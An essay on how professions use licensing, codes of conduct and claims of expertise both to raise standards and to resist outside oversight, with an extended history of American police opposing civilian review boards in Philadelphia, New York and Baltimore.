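# Professional status, licensing and codes of conduct as self-regulation and as resistance to outside oversight

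## What a profession is, and what it promises in exchange for governing itself

A profession is an occupation that claims specialised knowledge, a duty to the public and the right to set and enforce its own standards. Medicine and law are the usual models. Auditors, engineers, teachers and police officers have made the same claim with varying success, and some people now want to extend it to the engineers who build AI systems and the researchers who test them. Members of a profession typically control who may join, write a code of conduct and punish colleagues who break it. In return they ask legislators, courts and customers to leave most judgements about the work to the people who do it.

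The case for letting professions govern themselves is that outsiders have trouble judging their work. A patient whose surgeon recommends an operation usually cannot tell whether she needs it. She may not be able to tell afterwards whether it was done well, because some patients recover from bad surgery and some die after good surgery. A civil servant without medical training is in much the same position. So the state lets other surgeons judge, and gives them some mixture of legal monopoly, control over admission and freedom from detailed supervision. In return, they promise that every member will be competent and will use that competence for the client and the public, not only for personal gain. This bargain is a reconstruction of what each side seems to expect of the other, not a signed agreement, and its terms differ a good deal between countries and occupations.

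Sociologists have tried for decades to define exactly what separates professions from other skilled work, but they have not succeeded, according to Evetts (2018) in *Professions in Turbulent Times*. One of the better-known attempts is the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's encyclopedia entry *Professions* (1968), which lists three core criteria: formal training with a recognised way of validating it, skill in using what the training teaches, and some institutional means of making sure that members use their competence in socially responsible ways. Most disputes about self-regulation are about who should operate those institutional means.

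### The basic terms

Licensing, certification and registration sound alike but work quite differently. *Licensing* is a legal ban on doing certain work without permission, which the authority can later withdraw. Most American states license barbers, so a person who cuts hair for money there without a licence breaks the law. *Certification* is a credential that shows competence but does not stop others from doing the work. A garage, for example, can hire a mechanic with or without a trade certificate. *Registration* is a duty to be on a list and usually to follow some basic rules, often with no test of competence. Anyone who opens a café in Britain must register with the local council and accept hygiene inspections, but does not have to pass a cooking test.

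A *code of conduct* is a written set of rules for how members should behave. For example, an auditor may not own shares in a company whose accounts she checks. *Internal discipline* means that members of the occupation investigate and punish fellow members, as when a panel of lawyers suspends a colleague who has spent a client's money. *Self-regulation* is any rule-making, admission or discipline that members of the regulated occupation or industry control.

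*External oversight* is scrutiny by people who are outside both the occupation and its employers and who have power to investigate, publish or punish. For example, an ombudsman might take up a patient's complaint against a hospital and publish the findings. Even a thorough review by the hospital itself would not count as external oversight.

### Professions as an answer to a problem of trust

The older account of why professions exist is broadly favourable to them. In *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals*, a set of lectures from around 1900, Durkheim asked how a society could reconcile morality with unfettered markets. He thought such markets produced *anomie*, a condition in which people no longer feel bound by common rules, and looked to professional codes and civic values for a remedy. Colleagues know one another's work and value one another's good opinion, so they may be able to hold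 each other to rules that a distant state could not enforce.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the idea a more exact form in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), where he asked why the market for medical care differs so much from other markets. Physicians hardly advertised, rarely competed openly on price, and treated some poor patients for free. People expected them to give advice without regard to their own income, and to certify illness truthfully even when the patient wanted a different answer.

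Arrow traced these customs to uncertainty. A patient cannot try out a treatment before consuming it, and few people have the same severe illness often enough to learn from experience. The physician also knows far more than the patient about what the treatment is likely to do, and the patient cannot put a value on that information without already having it. Buyers usually know less than makers about how a product is made, but they have a good idea of what it will do for them, as drivers do with cars.

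In principle, the physician's superior knowledge would not worry patients if they could buy insurance against the failure of treatment or pay strictly by results. Such insurance barely exists, in part because an insurer cannot easily tell whether a bad result was avoidable. As a substitute guarantee, patients rely on a general belief in the physician's ability and on her social obligation to use it for them, and they let her make many of the choices about treatment. She has to look as if she deserves this trust, which in Arrow's view is why open bargaining and other visible signs of profit-seeking are taboo.

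Entry requirements can be explained in the same way, since they reduce the patient's uncertainty about quality. Arrow considered three policies for any occupation: license it, certify its members, or do nothing. He thought the choice should depend on how hard it is for customers to judge quality unaided and how serious their mistakes would be. Later economists developed this idea into formal models of minimum standards. Arrow acknowledged that physicians gain from restricted entry, but he doubted that they could have obtained it without public pressure from "deeper causes". He found the demand for guaranteed quality a more believable explanation than physicians using monopoly power to raise their incomes.

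Arrow's argument explains well enough why patients would want a guarantee, but it does much less to show that they get one. Two of his footnotes count against reading it as a defence of the profession. In one, he passes on a remark by the economist Reuben Kessel that licensing guarantees training but not continued good performance as medicine changes. In the other, he concedes that at some time in the past physicians may not have known much more than their patients. He could set this aside for his purposes because the market responds to what both sides believe. But it matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to grant self-regulation, because patients can trust a profession that has little to offer them.

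Arrow also saw that institutions that make up for the market's failures interfere with competition, so that the adjustment "puts obstacles in its own path". The health economist James C. Robinson, in a passage that the Cato Institute reprinted, notes the irony that Arrow set out this view of professionalism just before a massive and largely successful assault on it.

### Professions as a campaign for income and autonomy

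Much of that attack came from sociologists. They described *professionalisation*, the process by which an occupation seeks or obtains professional status, as a form of *social closure*, which means restricting entry to an occupation so that its members keep the income, status and authority attached to it. In a 1972 book, Terence Johnson treated professionalism as a way of controlling an occupation in which the producers decide what their customers need and how to supply it. He saw the talk of service as a successful ideology.

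Magali Sarfatti Larson came to study professions through badly paid architects who could lose their jobs from one day to the next, yet told a union organiser that joining a union would be "unprofessional". Her book *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) described the efforts of practitioners in England and the United States as a "professional project", and Larson (2018), in *Professions Today*, restates how it worked. Reformers within an occupation wanted shelter from unregulated competition. To get it, they had to make their service recognisably different from their rivals', so they put recruits through standard training that ended in a credential. The training was long and expensive, and recruits needed a protected position in the market as a reward for choosing it. Because competition could not produce that protection, the reformers had to ask the state for it and justify the request with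 principles from outside the market, such as competence and public service.

In Larson's account, the promise of service is part of how professions sell themselves, but that does not make it false. She still thinks professionals care about whether their work is useful, as well as its price, and she would defend the idea of a calling.

Her strongest evidence is a comparison between medicine and engineering. In the nineteenth century, engineers arguably had the better claim to scientific knowledge. Physicians were still competing with homeopaths for patients, and neither side won by showing better results. Yet medicine became the dominant profession. Its clients were unorganised individuals, hospitals gave its members a common base, and the demand for health had almost no limit. Engineers mostly worked for large employers who did not want to share control. If professional power came only from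 expertise that the public could not judge, engineers should have done at least as well as physicians.

Meanwhile, the economists Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets, using data from before the Second World War, had attributed part of physicians' higher incomes to restricted entry, though Arrow thought their calculations tenuous. Kessel went further and argued that physicians charged rich patients more than poor ones to maximise profits, as a discriminating monopolist would. Arrow replied that demand for medical care responds weakly to price: a rise of 1 per cent reduces the quantity that patients buy by less than 1 per cent. A monopolist in that position would take in more money for less work by raising the price, and would keep raising it until demand became more responsive. Physicians had evidently stopped before that point. This is a good argument that they were not maximising profits,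 but restricted entry may still have kept their incomes higher than they would otherwise have been.

The trust account doesn't easily explain why barbers are licensed, since customers can judge a haircut themselves. Arrow himself lists barbering and undertaking among the licensed trades. The weakness of the closure account is that it can make any rise in standards look like a tactic. Larson now finds several faults in her own book. She treated each profession as a single actor with a plan from the start, when its leaders first had to create that unity. She ignored that the classic professions were mostly male and white. And she looked only at two countries with fairly passive states. In Germany, the state set and administered strict examinations, so experts gained standing without controlling how their competence was tested. This weakens the bargain as professions like to present it, since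 the public got certified experts without giving them that control.

Eliot Freidson, an American sociologist of medicine, both criticised and defended professional self-government. In *Profession of Medicine* (1970) he argued that physicians owed their autonomy to political support, and that a group which answers only to itself tends to overestimate its own knowledge and virtue. By 2001, as Evetts recounts, he was defending professionalism as a third way of organising work, alongside markets and managers, and as the best of the three for expert services. The two positions are compatible, because self-government can make experts complacent and still be a better way to organise their work than the alternatives.

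### Territory, timing and employers

Neither account covers professionals' daily work in much detail. The sociologist Andrew Abbott started from that work in *The System of Professions* (1988). An occupation's *jurisdiction* is the set of tasks over which it successfully claims control. Abbott argued that occupations constantly compete for tasks, so one group's gain is usually another's loss. An occupation's claim can extend well beyond the work that needs the most training. Arrow complained in 1963 that licensing laws reserved all medical practice to physicians, including jobs such as immunisation that people with less training could do more cheaply. Excluding other occupations matters for oversight because rivals with overlapping knowledge are among the few potential critics who can follow the technical argument. A profession that wins exclusive control of a task may therefore lose informed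 critics as well as competitors.

Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence. People begin to do the work full time, then set up a training school, which sooner or later acquires a university connection. They form a local association and then a national one. Legal protection comes towards the end, and a formal code of ethics comes last. Wilensky thought that autonomous expertise and an ideal of service, rather than licences or certificates, made an occupation a profession. Still, if the sequence is right, many occupations obtained their privileges before they wrote down what they promised in return.

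All this assumes that practitioners make the claim themselves. Evetts borrows a distinction between professionalisation "from within", where an occupation uses the language of professionalism to win standing and regulatory powers for itself, and "from above", where employers and managers impose it. She thinks professionalisation from above is now the common case in service work. Workers tend to welcome the title because it suggests discretion and respect, but they often get targets, standard procedures and performance reviews, with managers rather than colleagues deciding what good work is. Larson's architects had absorbed a version of this when they turned down the union.

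Self-regulation by an occupation applies to individual practitioners, whereas self-regulation by companies applies to firms. A nurse keeps the same licence and code when she moves from one hospital to another. She can lose her right to practise for serious misconduct, and the code may give her grounds to refuse an order. Companies write rules for their own products and conduct, either alone or through a trade association, as the American film studios do when their association rates films. A firm that breaks the rules may lose a label or its membership, but the scheme gives its employees no independent standing. A professional body can therefore act as a check on an employer in a way that the employer's own rules cannot, although neither amounts to external oversight.

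In practice, professions and businesses overlap. The partners of a large audit firm, for example, belong to a profession and also own a business. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Professions and Organizations*, describe how research had turned towards such firms over the preceding fifteen years. Evetts adds that these organisations increasingly decide which solutions a client may have, a choice once governed by the profession's ethical code, and that some lobby the state to change professional regulation in their favour. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) looked back on his article and expected future occupations to combine professional and bureaucratic elements. In such cases, an employer may have written most of a code that carries a profession's name.

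### The dual effect as a claim that evidence can test

The *dual effect* is the claim that a single professional measure both raises standards and weakens external oversight. One reason to expect both is that, in Arrow's account, patients rely on a general belief in the physician instead of direct observation, so the better a profession's guarantees look, the less reason anyone else has to check. This argument is not evidence that the effect occurs, and a loose version of the claim is almost impossible to refute, because supporters can always point to better training and critics to a closed hearing. A fair test would compare the results of a particular measure in a particular place with what happened before or elsewhere, and would assess standards and scrutiny separately.

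A rise in standards has to produce better results for clients or the public, such as fewer deaths after routine operations, fewer sets of accounts that later prove false, or fewer unlawful arrests. Longer courses and harder examinations are only means to that end, as Kessel's remark about training implies. Results may also improve for other reasons. Medicine consolidated its position after it had accepted the discoveries of bacteriology, so anyone who simply compared results before and after licensing would credit it with gains that came from bacteriology. Entry rules can also improve the service for some people while pricing others out, and doctors' results do not include people who never see a doctor.

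Scrutiny is lost when outsiders lose the power to investigate, publish or punish, or when they keep that power but stop using it because they defer to the profession. The number of outside investigations is a poor guide on its own, since it may fall because there is less to investigate. Better measures are how many serious failures lead to an outside inquiry, what records the investigators can obtain, and how often they overturn the profession's own findings. The hardest loss to detect is an oversight body that was never created because legislators accepted that the profession was handling the problem. To establish that this happened, a historian needs evidence of who opposed the body and what persuaded the legislators.

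Either effect can occur without the other. A competence test may improve the work without changing what courts and inspectors do. A legislature may accept a code that nobody enforces and that changes no one's behaviour, so the public loses some scrutiny and gets nothing in return. Licensing may also strengthen outside oversight, which critics of professions tend to overlook. It creates a register, a complaints file and a penalty, and outsiders with access to them may be better able to hold practitioners to account than before.

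Policing is a useful case for studying both effects because it came late to professional status and had much to improve. As *Professionalism, the police role, and occupational ethics* (1996) points out, police forces long recruited from groups of low or modest standing and selected as much for physique and technical proficiency as for intellect. American reformers tried to change that, but they also used the language of professionalism to resist oversight by politicians and, later, civilian reviewers.

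## How American police used professional status against political control and civilian review

In the nineteenth century, the party that ran an American city usually ran its police as well. A recruit needed a political patron more than any qualification. New York had a written list of the usual payments for promotion, which were $1,600 to become a sergeant and between $12,000 and $15,000 to become a captain. Saloons, gambling dens and brothels bought protection from arrest, and those on the wrong side politically could expect raids. When New York opened one of the first police training schools in 1913, recruits took no tests and instructors did not take attendance.

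Bittner (1970), in *The Functions of the Police in Modern Society*, dates this patronage system from the middle of the nineteenth century to the 1930s. Police chiefs depended on political favour to keep their posts, so they answered to the city bosses. The first police reformers meant politicians when they complained about outside interference, and they had good reason to complain.

### What Vollmer, Wilson and Parker changed

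August Vollmer, the police chief of Berkeley, California, led the reform movement in the early twentieth century. He encouraged college-educated people to join the force at a time when most departments had no meaningful entry standards. He and his allies also wanted training for recruits before they went on patrol, specialised squads for problems such as juvenile crime, and chiefs with experience of running large organisations.

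O. W. Wilson, who had served under Vollmer as a young officer, put much of this into a textbook, *Police Administration* (1950), which became the standard work in the field. In it he told chiefs how to manage personnel and how to allocate patrols rationally. Wilson later ran the Chicago police. William Parker, chief in Los Angeles from 1950 to 1966, led the department many people regarded as the most professional in the country.

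Sklansky (2011), in *The Persistent Pull of Police Professionalism*, defines the programme by the middle of the century as having three elements: police departments should concentrate on suppressing crime; they should do so objectively and scientifically, free from political influence; and they should centralise and rationalise authority within the department.

Each element made political interference harder. Under the old system, a ward boss who wanted a favour could go to the local captain, who ran his district with little control from the chief. Once headquarters controlled promotions and assignments, the captain had less to offer. Radios and patrol cars let headquarters send officers straight to callers. Concentrating on crime probably helped too, because few people thought of catching burglars as a party matter, unlike deciding which saloons to close.

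Stone and Travis (2011), in *Toward a New Professionalism in Policing*, criticize this period but credit it with some gains. Hiring standards, technical skills and stricter supervision improved some services, and some chiefs escaped the control of ward bosses and corrupt mayors. Once police gave priority to emergency calls, anyone with a telephone could get a police car, whereas previously it had helped to know the right people. Bittner went further and thought that brutality, corruption and sloth had once been endemic but were now sporadic.

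Bittner presented this as common knowledge and did not measure it. New York's record suggests that progress was very uneven. Chronopoulos (2015) recounts in *Police Misconduct, Community Opposition, and Urban Governance in New York City, 1945–1965* that the FBI announced in 1949 that it could no longer publish the city's crime figures because they were too untrustworthy. When the department began to record complaints more honestly the next year, reported burglaries rose by 1,300 per cent. Almost fifty patrolmen then lost their jobs over a gambling scandal, and another 150 officers resigned or retired.

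Francis Adams, a reforming commissioner, reorganised the New York force in 1954. Within a year, the share of major felonies that the police counted as solved rose from 23.5 to 36.5 per cent. A defender of professionalism would hope for this kind of result, but the department had a history of inventing its numbers.

The reformers paid much less attention to how officers treated people on the street, and wrote little about controlling force, searches or interrogations. Police leaders also claimed the independence of a profession before they had built much of the self-regulation that other professions offer in return. The International Association of Chiefs of Police adopted a Law Enforcement Code of Ethics in 1957, but the movement did not press for accredited professional schools like those in law and medicine, or for *decertification*, which means withdrawing an officer's authority to work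 anywhere in a jurisdiction.

### How an argument against politicians became one against citizens

The case against ward bosses' control of the police was that policing takes skill and knowledge, so departments should choose and promote officers for their ability, and politicians should not decide whom the police arrest. Few people outside the party machines would have disagreed.

Police leaders went on to argue that because police work takes special knowledge, only people with that knowledge can judge whether an officer has done it well. Halpern (1974), in *Police Employee Organizations and Accountability Procedures in Three Cities*, found this claim in Philadelphia, Baltimore and Buffalo. An official of the Fraternal Order of Police, a national police association, testified in Philadelphia that only policemen, not lawyers, judges or ordinary civilians, could evaluate how much force an arrest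 justified. In Buffalo, the head of the Policeman's Benevolent Association asked whether doctors or lawyers would want non-professionals reviewing them.

A *civilian review board* is a panel of citizens that takes complaints about officers and recommends what the police commissioner should do. A mayor usually appoints its members, and they usually have no police training. People who already believed that only officers could judge officers could therefore easily see such a board as political interference, like that of the ward bosses.

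The argument goes wrong at the second step. A ward boss wanted to influence arrests and promotions for his party's benefit, whereas a review board examines afterwards whether an officer broke the rules. That sometimes takes expertise, such as knowing whether a different hold would have restrained a suspect more safely. But nobody needs police training to see that beating a man in handcuffs is wrong. A board can also ask experts to explain technical points, as a court does when a patient sues a surgeon.

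The comparison with medicine is weak for another reason. In Arrow's account, patients defer to a physician because they believe she will use her knowledge for them. A person under arrest has no such relationship with the officer. Bittner thought the police differed from every other branch of civil government in having the right and duty to use force on only a reasonable belief that it was justified. That power seems a reason to subject police to more outside oversight than doctors.

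Police also had less expertise than the argument required. Bittner cites the Los Angeles department's own report for 1963, when it answered more than two million calls for service, fewer than 200,000 of which involved investigating reported crimes. An officer could be an excellent crime-fighter and have no special training for most of what people asked him to do. Even on crime, Wilson conceded in his textbook that the available data were too crude to make indexes of efficiency very useful. Departments asked the public to trust their methods but had little evidence about which ones worked.

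Some chiefs took a similar attitude to the courts, which placed new limits on searches and interrogations in the 1960s. In remarks that Bittner reproduces, Wilson said that if he followed some court decisions literally, the public would justifiably demand his removal. Parker anticipated that officers would ignore legal limits when the immediate public welfare seemed to require it. This position was awkward because both men wanted the police to be independent of public opinion, but were now using it as a reason not to obey judges.

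Courts saw only a small part of police work. In Detroit, only 75 of the 3,047 prostitution arrests made over six months led to a prosecution. Police made many of these arrests to harass people, with no intention of taking them to court. Because excluding illegally obtained evidence does nothing for people who are never tried, the best practical argument for a complaints board is that it can at least hear from them.

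### Philadelphia's advisory board, 1958–1969

Philadelphia created the country's first civilian review board. According to the US Justice Department's COPS Office, which supports community policing, the local American Civil Liberties Union began lobbying for one in 1957 because of strained relations between the police and Black residents. Mayor Richardson Dilworth could not get enough votes on the city council, so he set up a five-member board by executive order in October 1958. Its hearings revealed police practices such as disrupting interracial social gatherings, according to SNAC's archival profile, *Police Advisory Board of Philadelphia (Pa.)*.

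The Fraternal Order of Police sued a year later. The city charter allowed civilian boards to advise city agencies but not to run them. The order argued that because the police commissioner invariably followed the board's recommendations, the board was in effect disciplining officers and exceeding its advisory role.

The two sides settled in February 1960. The board was renamed the Police Advisory Board, and the order won the right to represent officers at its hearings. Most officers could not afford a private lawyer or did not want to hire one, so the settlement gave them a new reason to belong to the order. The board attracted little attention for more than four years afterwards.

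John Harrington, a police sergeant, revived the dispute after he was elected president of the order's Philadelphia lodge in 1964, having lost in 1960 and 1962. He began to say that the board had uncovered little misconduct but had damaged morale and efficiency. That August, three days of rioting injured a hundred police officers and more than two hundred civilians. Harrington blamed the board, saying that without it officers would have grabbed the rioters and hit those who resisted with blackjacks.

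Harrington became national president of the order in 1965 after promising to make fighting review boards his first priority. The order sued again, and a Philadelphia court ruled that the board had exceeded its advisory power by reviewing the police. Halpern dates the ruling to March 1966, but Today in Civil Liberties History's *Court Ends Philadelphia Police Advisory Board* gives 29 March 1967. Mayor James Tate told the city's lawyers to delay their appeal and gave no public reason. The lawyers went ahead only after some board members threatened to appeal on their own.

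In 1969 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled against the police, reversing the decision and upholding the mayor's authority to create the board. By then the board was understaffed, had almost no budget and had not held hearings for almost three years. The police had also persuaded Tate, who announced that December, at a promotion ceremony in police headquarters, that he was disbanding the board as a "Christmas gift" to the force. Frank Rizzo, then police commissioner, also called the decision a Christmas present, according to an editorial in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020).

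Officers had little to fear from the board's recommendations, which never included dismissal. Between 1958 and 1965, only 24 per cent of its hearings led to discipline. A deputy commissioner told Halpern that the department's own panel disciplined the officer in 95 per cent of the 61 cases that civilians initiated in 1970, and that over 40 per cent of the accused lost their jobs. The two rates may not be comparable, because a department that sends only its strongest cases to a hearing will have a high rate of discipline. Halpern also had very little access to the department's files. Still, police leaders maintained that the internal panel was harsher. If they believed this, their fight was more about who had the right to judge officers than about how severely officers would be punished.

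The dispute in Buffalo shows that the objection to civilian review boards could extend to other bodies. The city never had a review board, but when its Commission on Human Relations investigated an officer's fatal shooting of an unarmed Black youth in 1966, the police association accused the commission of acting like one. Critics of the investigation later helped to defeat a proposal to let the commission compel witnesses to appear. The commission's director insisted that it had not retreated, but when Halpern wrote eight years later, it had not begun or published another independent investigation of an officer. It referred complaints to the police department if it could not settle them informally. The commission kept its formal powers but apparently stopped using them, a loss of scrutiny that would not show up in a list of official bodies.

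### New York and the 1966 referendum

New York's first complaints board consisted entirely of police officials. In 1952, after complaints from civil rights groups, the Justice Department sent FBI agents to investigate police brutality in the city. Police Commissioner George Monaghan objected that the investigation would destroy morale. He privately agreed with federal officials that his department would investigate itself and the FBI would temporarily suspend its inquiry.

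A few weeks later, patrolmen beat two handcuffed men, Jacob Jackson and Samuel Crawford. Monaghan refused to let FBI agents interview the officers and instead sent an internal report that a federal prosecutor considered worthless. The agreement became public in 1953. The Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, which acted as the officers' union, responded with a 42-page statement claiming that communists were using civil rights groups to weaken the police. To calm the controversy, the department set up a Civilian Complaint Review Board of three police officials who reported to the commissioner. Chronopoulos judges that the board gave complaints a formal procedure but did little to change the department's record on brutality.

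Civil rights groups kept asking for civilians on the board. Eighteen organisations had formed a coalition in 1950, as a former campaigner recalls in ZNetwork. In July 1964 a white police lieutenant shot and killed a Black student, and a protest in Harlem grew into about a week of unrest. John Lindsay, who became mayor in 1966, decided to add civilian members. The City of New York's official history of the board traces part of the case for them to a report by the lawyer Lawrence Walsh, who thought they would give the public confidence in the board's impartiality. His argument did not depend on civilians knowing more about policing than the police.

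Police Commissioner Vincent Broderick opposed civilian review before the union's campaign began, calling it a "cruel hoax" that would lower morale, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *NYC Police Commissioner Opposes Civilian Review of the Police in Letter to Mayor*. Lindsay went ahead with a board of seven, four of them civilians. WNYC's *Police Corruption and the Civilian Review Board* quotes the union's president, John Cassese, as saying in the same statement that he was "sick and tired of giving in to minority groups" and that any board with civilians on it would harm the department's work.

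The union petitioned for a referendum with the stated aim of preserving the "independence and integrity of police service". Vollmer could have used the same phrase against the ward bosses. The court's opinion in *Cassese v. Katz* records that the union's proposal would have limited the power of the mayor and the commissioner to authorise any board even to receive civilian complaints. A rival petition would have restricted board membership to deputy police commissioners.

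According to Gotham Center's *How the Police Benevolent Association Became a Political Force*, the association vowed to spend its entire $1.5 million treasury on the campaign against civilian review. A Madison Avenue advertising executive helped with the campaign. One pamphlet claimed, without evidence, that good officers were retiring early to escape the rule of "amateur" review boards. Cassese predicted that the city would have no police department left after a year.

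The board's defenders were more distinguished than its opponents. City Journal lists the *New York Times*, the *New York Post*, the American Civil Liberties Union and the City Bar Association among them. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *How a Campaign for Racial Trust Turned Sour* describes how lawyers, clergy, union leaders and actors such as Henry Fonda joined a coalition to save the board.

On 8 November 1966, New York City voters abolished the civilian-majority review board by about two to one. Today in Civil Liberties History's *NYC Voters Abolish Civilian Complaint Review Board for the Police* reports that many observers thought fear of crime was a major factor. The city did not get a fully independent board until 1993.

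In both New York and Philadelphia, police leaders who claimed professional independence and complained of political interference won by political means. Harrington used the issue to win two elections within the Fraternal Order of Police. Cassese took his case to New York's voters, and in Philadelphia a mayor ended the review board as a favour to the police.

### Autonomy for the department, not the officer

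Sklansky quotes an earlier writer who observed that the autonomy claimed under police professionalism was mainly for the institution and only secondarily, in a very limited way, for the people who worked in it. Police chiefs meant something different by professional autonomy than a surgeon, who usually means freedom to use her own judgement. Officers worked in large bureaucracies under detailed rules from their superiors, some of which covered hair length and off-duty behaviour. Most of this was what Evetts calls professionalisation from above.

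New York's police union had resisted its own commissioners' attempts at discipline for years before the referendum on civilian review. When Commissioner Adams and his chief inspector, Stephen Kennedy, tried to improve discipline in 1954, the union accused them of spying on patrolmen and reporting them for drinking coffee on duty or wearing socks of the wrong colour. Kennedy later became commissioner and demoted or transferred hundreds of officers, and the union resisted him too. Its leaders objected to almost anyone who might punish their members, whether amateurs or the most professional commissioners the city had.

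Halpern noticed that reforming chiefs had partly created this problem. Donald Pomerleau, who became Baltimore's police commissioner in 1966 after a major scandal, raised educational requirements, lengthened training and increased starting salaries by 40 per cent. Officers who had heard that they were professionals then found military-style discipline odd, and they organised to get more say over it.

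Chiefs and police associations could therefore fight over discipline inside the department and cooperate against anyone outside it. When a civic group in Baltimore proposed a citizens' board in 1970, Pomerleau called an unpublicised meeting with the two employee organisations to agree to oppose it together. He had already faced criticism from the city's Community Relations Commission and did not want to lead a public fight about race, so he let the organisations lead it. At least one politician who had wanted more outside review dropped the idea when he saw how hard they would resist.

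### Why the professional model lost its standing

Sklansky writes that the professional model was "thoroughly discredited" by the early 1980s. Critics blamed it for making departments insular, arrogant, resistant to outside criticism and ineffective at handling social unrest.

One problem was that professional policing had not delivered the results it promised. Crime rose through the 1960s and 1970s. Stone and Travis write that professional crime-fighting relied on three tactics: patrolling in cars, responding quickly to calls, and investigating crimes after they happened. Researchers found that random patrol was ineffective, that faster response made no difference to the vast majority of calls, and that investigations failed to solve most crimes. These findings undermined the police's claim to special knowledge, which was the main reason for letting them judge themselves.

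The riots further damaged the police's claim to professional authority. In 1968 the Kerner Commission, which President Johnson had appointed to investigate them, observed that many serious disturbances had happened in cities with some of the best-trained and most professional police in the country. Better management had not earned the trust of Black residents, and there was little reason to expect it to. New Orleans had 177 Black officers in 1870 and none by 1910, and it did not hire another until 1950. As late as 1961, a third of the departments in one survey still restricted Black officers' power to make felony arrests. Until then, the officers whom the public was supposed to trust to judge their colleagues were overwhelmingly white men, often in cities where the people complaining were Black.

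The civilian police commission in Los Angeles had formal authority over the department throughout Parker's time, but for decades its members deferred to strong-willed chiefs. After officers beat Rodney King in 1991, a commission of inquiry called the police commission's authority "illusory". Parker's professional reputation and his political strength were probably both reasons for the deference, and it is hard to separate the two.

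In the 1980s, reformers turned to *community policing*, which reversed Sklansky's three elements. Departments were to pursue goals beyond crime control, choose them in consultation with residents, and give more authority to officers in the neighbourhoods. Consultation is weaker than external oversight, since residents at a meeting usually cannot demand records or punish anyone. But it meant accepting that people outside the police had something to contribute.

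### Whether a new professionalism can accept outsiders

Stone and Travis think the critics gave professionalism an undeserved bad name. In their view, mid-century policing was at best a quasi-profession. Chiefs managed officers like soldiers or factory workers, whereas real professionals depend on continuous training, ethical standards and pride in their work.

"Toward a New Professionalism in Policing" proposes a "New Professionalism" with four elements: accountability, legitimacy, innovation and national coherence. Accountability means accepting an obligation to answer to civilian review boards, city councils, inspectors general, government auditors, courts and journalists, as well as to superior officers. Legitimacy means policing with the consent and support of the people being policed, especially those with the most reason to distrust the police. National coherence means that officers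 have skills and standards they can take from one department to another, as engineers and doctors can when they change jobs.

This reverses the argument Harrington and Cassese made. By this definition, an officer who refuses to answer to a civilian board would be unprofessional. Stone and Travis claim that the best departments now embrace accountability. After Los Angeles officers used excessive force at an immigrants' rights rally in 2007, the chief, William Bratton, admitted the error within days and reassigned the commander. New York's department publishes an annual account of every time an officer fires a gun. In 2008 there were 105 such incidents. In 49 of them, officers were in conflict with someone, and they killed 12 people and injured 18.

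These are improvements on Monaghan's conduct in 1952. In both cases, though, the department was describing its own conduct. They show that police leaders can be more candid, but they offer little evidence of how a department responds when an outside body wants to see something the department would rather keep private. In 2015 New York's inspector general for the police, an office created two years earlier, found that the department had no central system for data on its use of force. The department had been open about shootings but had not centrally collected the figures an outsider would ask for first.

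Sklansky doubts that adding accountability to the definition will be enough, because Wilson had already told chiefs in his textbook to hold people responsible for how they used their authority, to treat all citizens fairly and to seek public cooperation. Chiefs who followed Wilson mostly adopted the technology and management methods, which were the book's main subjects. Sklansky expects something similar this time, because the picture of an expert corps fighting crime with advanced equipment excites officers and comforts the public, while talking to angry residents in a church basement does neither.

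He concedes that trusting police expertise is more reasonable than it used to be, because officers are better educated and more diverse, and departments know more about reducing serious crime. But he cites a sociologist who spent six years watching management meetings in three departments and concluded that the police almost never used their crime data to question existing strategies. If so, better information will not necessarily make departments more self-critical.

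Both sides quote the same remark by Mark Moore, one of the scholars who promoted community policing. Moore argued in the 1980s that reformers should name their strategy after the part that police found hardest, because police liked working on more sophisticated attacks on crime and that work would "take care of itself". Stone and Travis accept this argument but think that professionalism can include it. Sklansky thinks the word "professionalism" draws attention away from the harder part.

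Sklansky has the better historical evidence, because Wilson's case shows that a standard textbook can include good language about accountability for decades without much effect. But a board with legal powers might have more effect than a passage in a textbook. The weakness in Stone and Travis's proposal is that it depends on the police accepting the obligation. Philadelphia's board shows how fragile such acceptance can be, and some state legislatures have more recently restricted civilian boards.

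### How much of the resistance professionalism explains

Police did not need professionalism to resist outside oversight. New York's department was corrupt and badly run in the early 1950s, yet its leaders tried hard to keep the FBI out. They mostly talked about morale and communism, and would probably have fought civilian review even if nobody had ever described policing as a profession.

There is better evidence that professional ambition made a difference in Baltimore, where officers had two competing organisations. One was an ordinary trade union, whose director came from the labour movement and cared most about pay and grievances. The other was the local lodge of the Fraternal Order of Police, whose leaders thought of it as a professional association. Both opposed a review board, but the lodge's president said that fight made up three-quarters of his work for policemen's rights. Halpern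 suggests that a board threatened the lodge's idea of itself as a professional body. He also gives a less flattering explanation, that the lodge's leaders had to win elections and the union's director did not. Two organisations in one city are too few to show which mattered more.

Much of the resistance's strength came from unions, which had lawyers, money and members who voted. Union contracts later gave officers further protection from discipline. But union power does not explain why Broderick and Pomerleau opposed civilian review, or why the chiefs' own association adopted a formal statement against it in 1964. Chiefs and unions sometimes clashed over discipline, but Halpern found that they shared an interest in the department's autonomy, and the belief that police should judge police suited both.

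Race was a large part of why the boards were created and why they were abolished. Black residents and civil rights groups made most of the complaints, and Cassese appealed openly to white resentment of them. After the riots, many voters saw a choice between supporting the police and supporting disorder. It seems unlikely that most New York voters based their decision on arguments about professional autonomy.

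Civil service rules, which reformers had used to stop politicians from hiring and firing at will, probably mattered least in these two disputes. They can make it hard for a chief to dismiss a bad officer, but they do not explain why anyone would object so strongly to a board that could only make recommendations.

Professionalism gave police a respectable reason to resist outside oversight. A police chief could tell a mayor, or a union lawyer could tell a court, that only experts can judge experts, without mentioning race or self-interest. The argument also drew moral authority from the earlier and largely justified campaign against the ward bosses. But the reforms themselves, which included college recruits, proper training and central command, did not require anyone to abolish a review board, and Philadelphia's department operated alongside one for years. Harrington said the board made officers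 less effective, but Halpern records no evidence for this claim.

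## What codes of conduct require, and whether they change behaviour

A code of conduct usually contains both ideals, such as serving the public, and rules specific enough for a member to break, such as a ban on taking gifts. The preamble to the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the computing societies ACM and IEEE-CS jointly approved, defends including both on the grounds that the details can become "legalistic and tedious" without the aspirations, and the aspirations can become "high sounding but empty" without the details. Including both is sensible, but the code can still be useless if nothing happens to members who break it.

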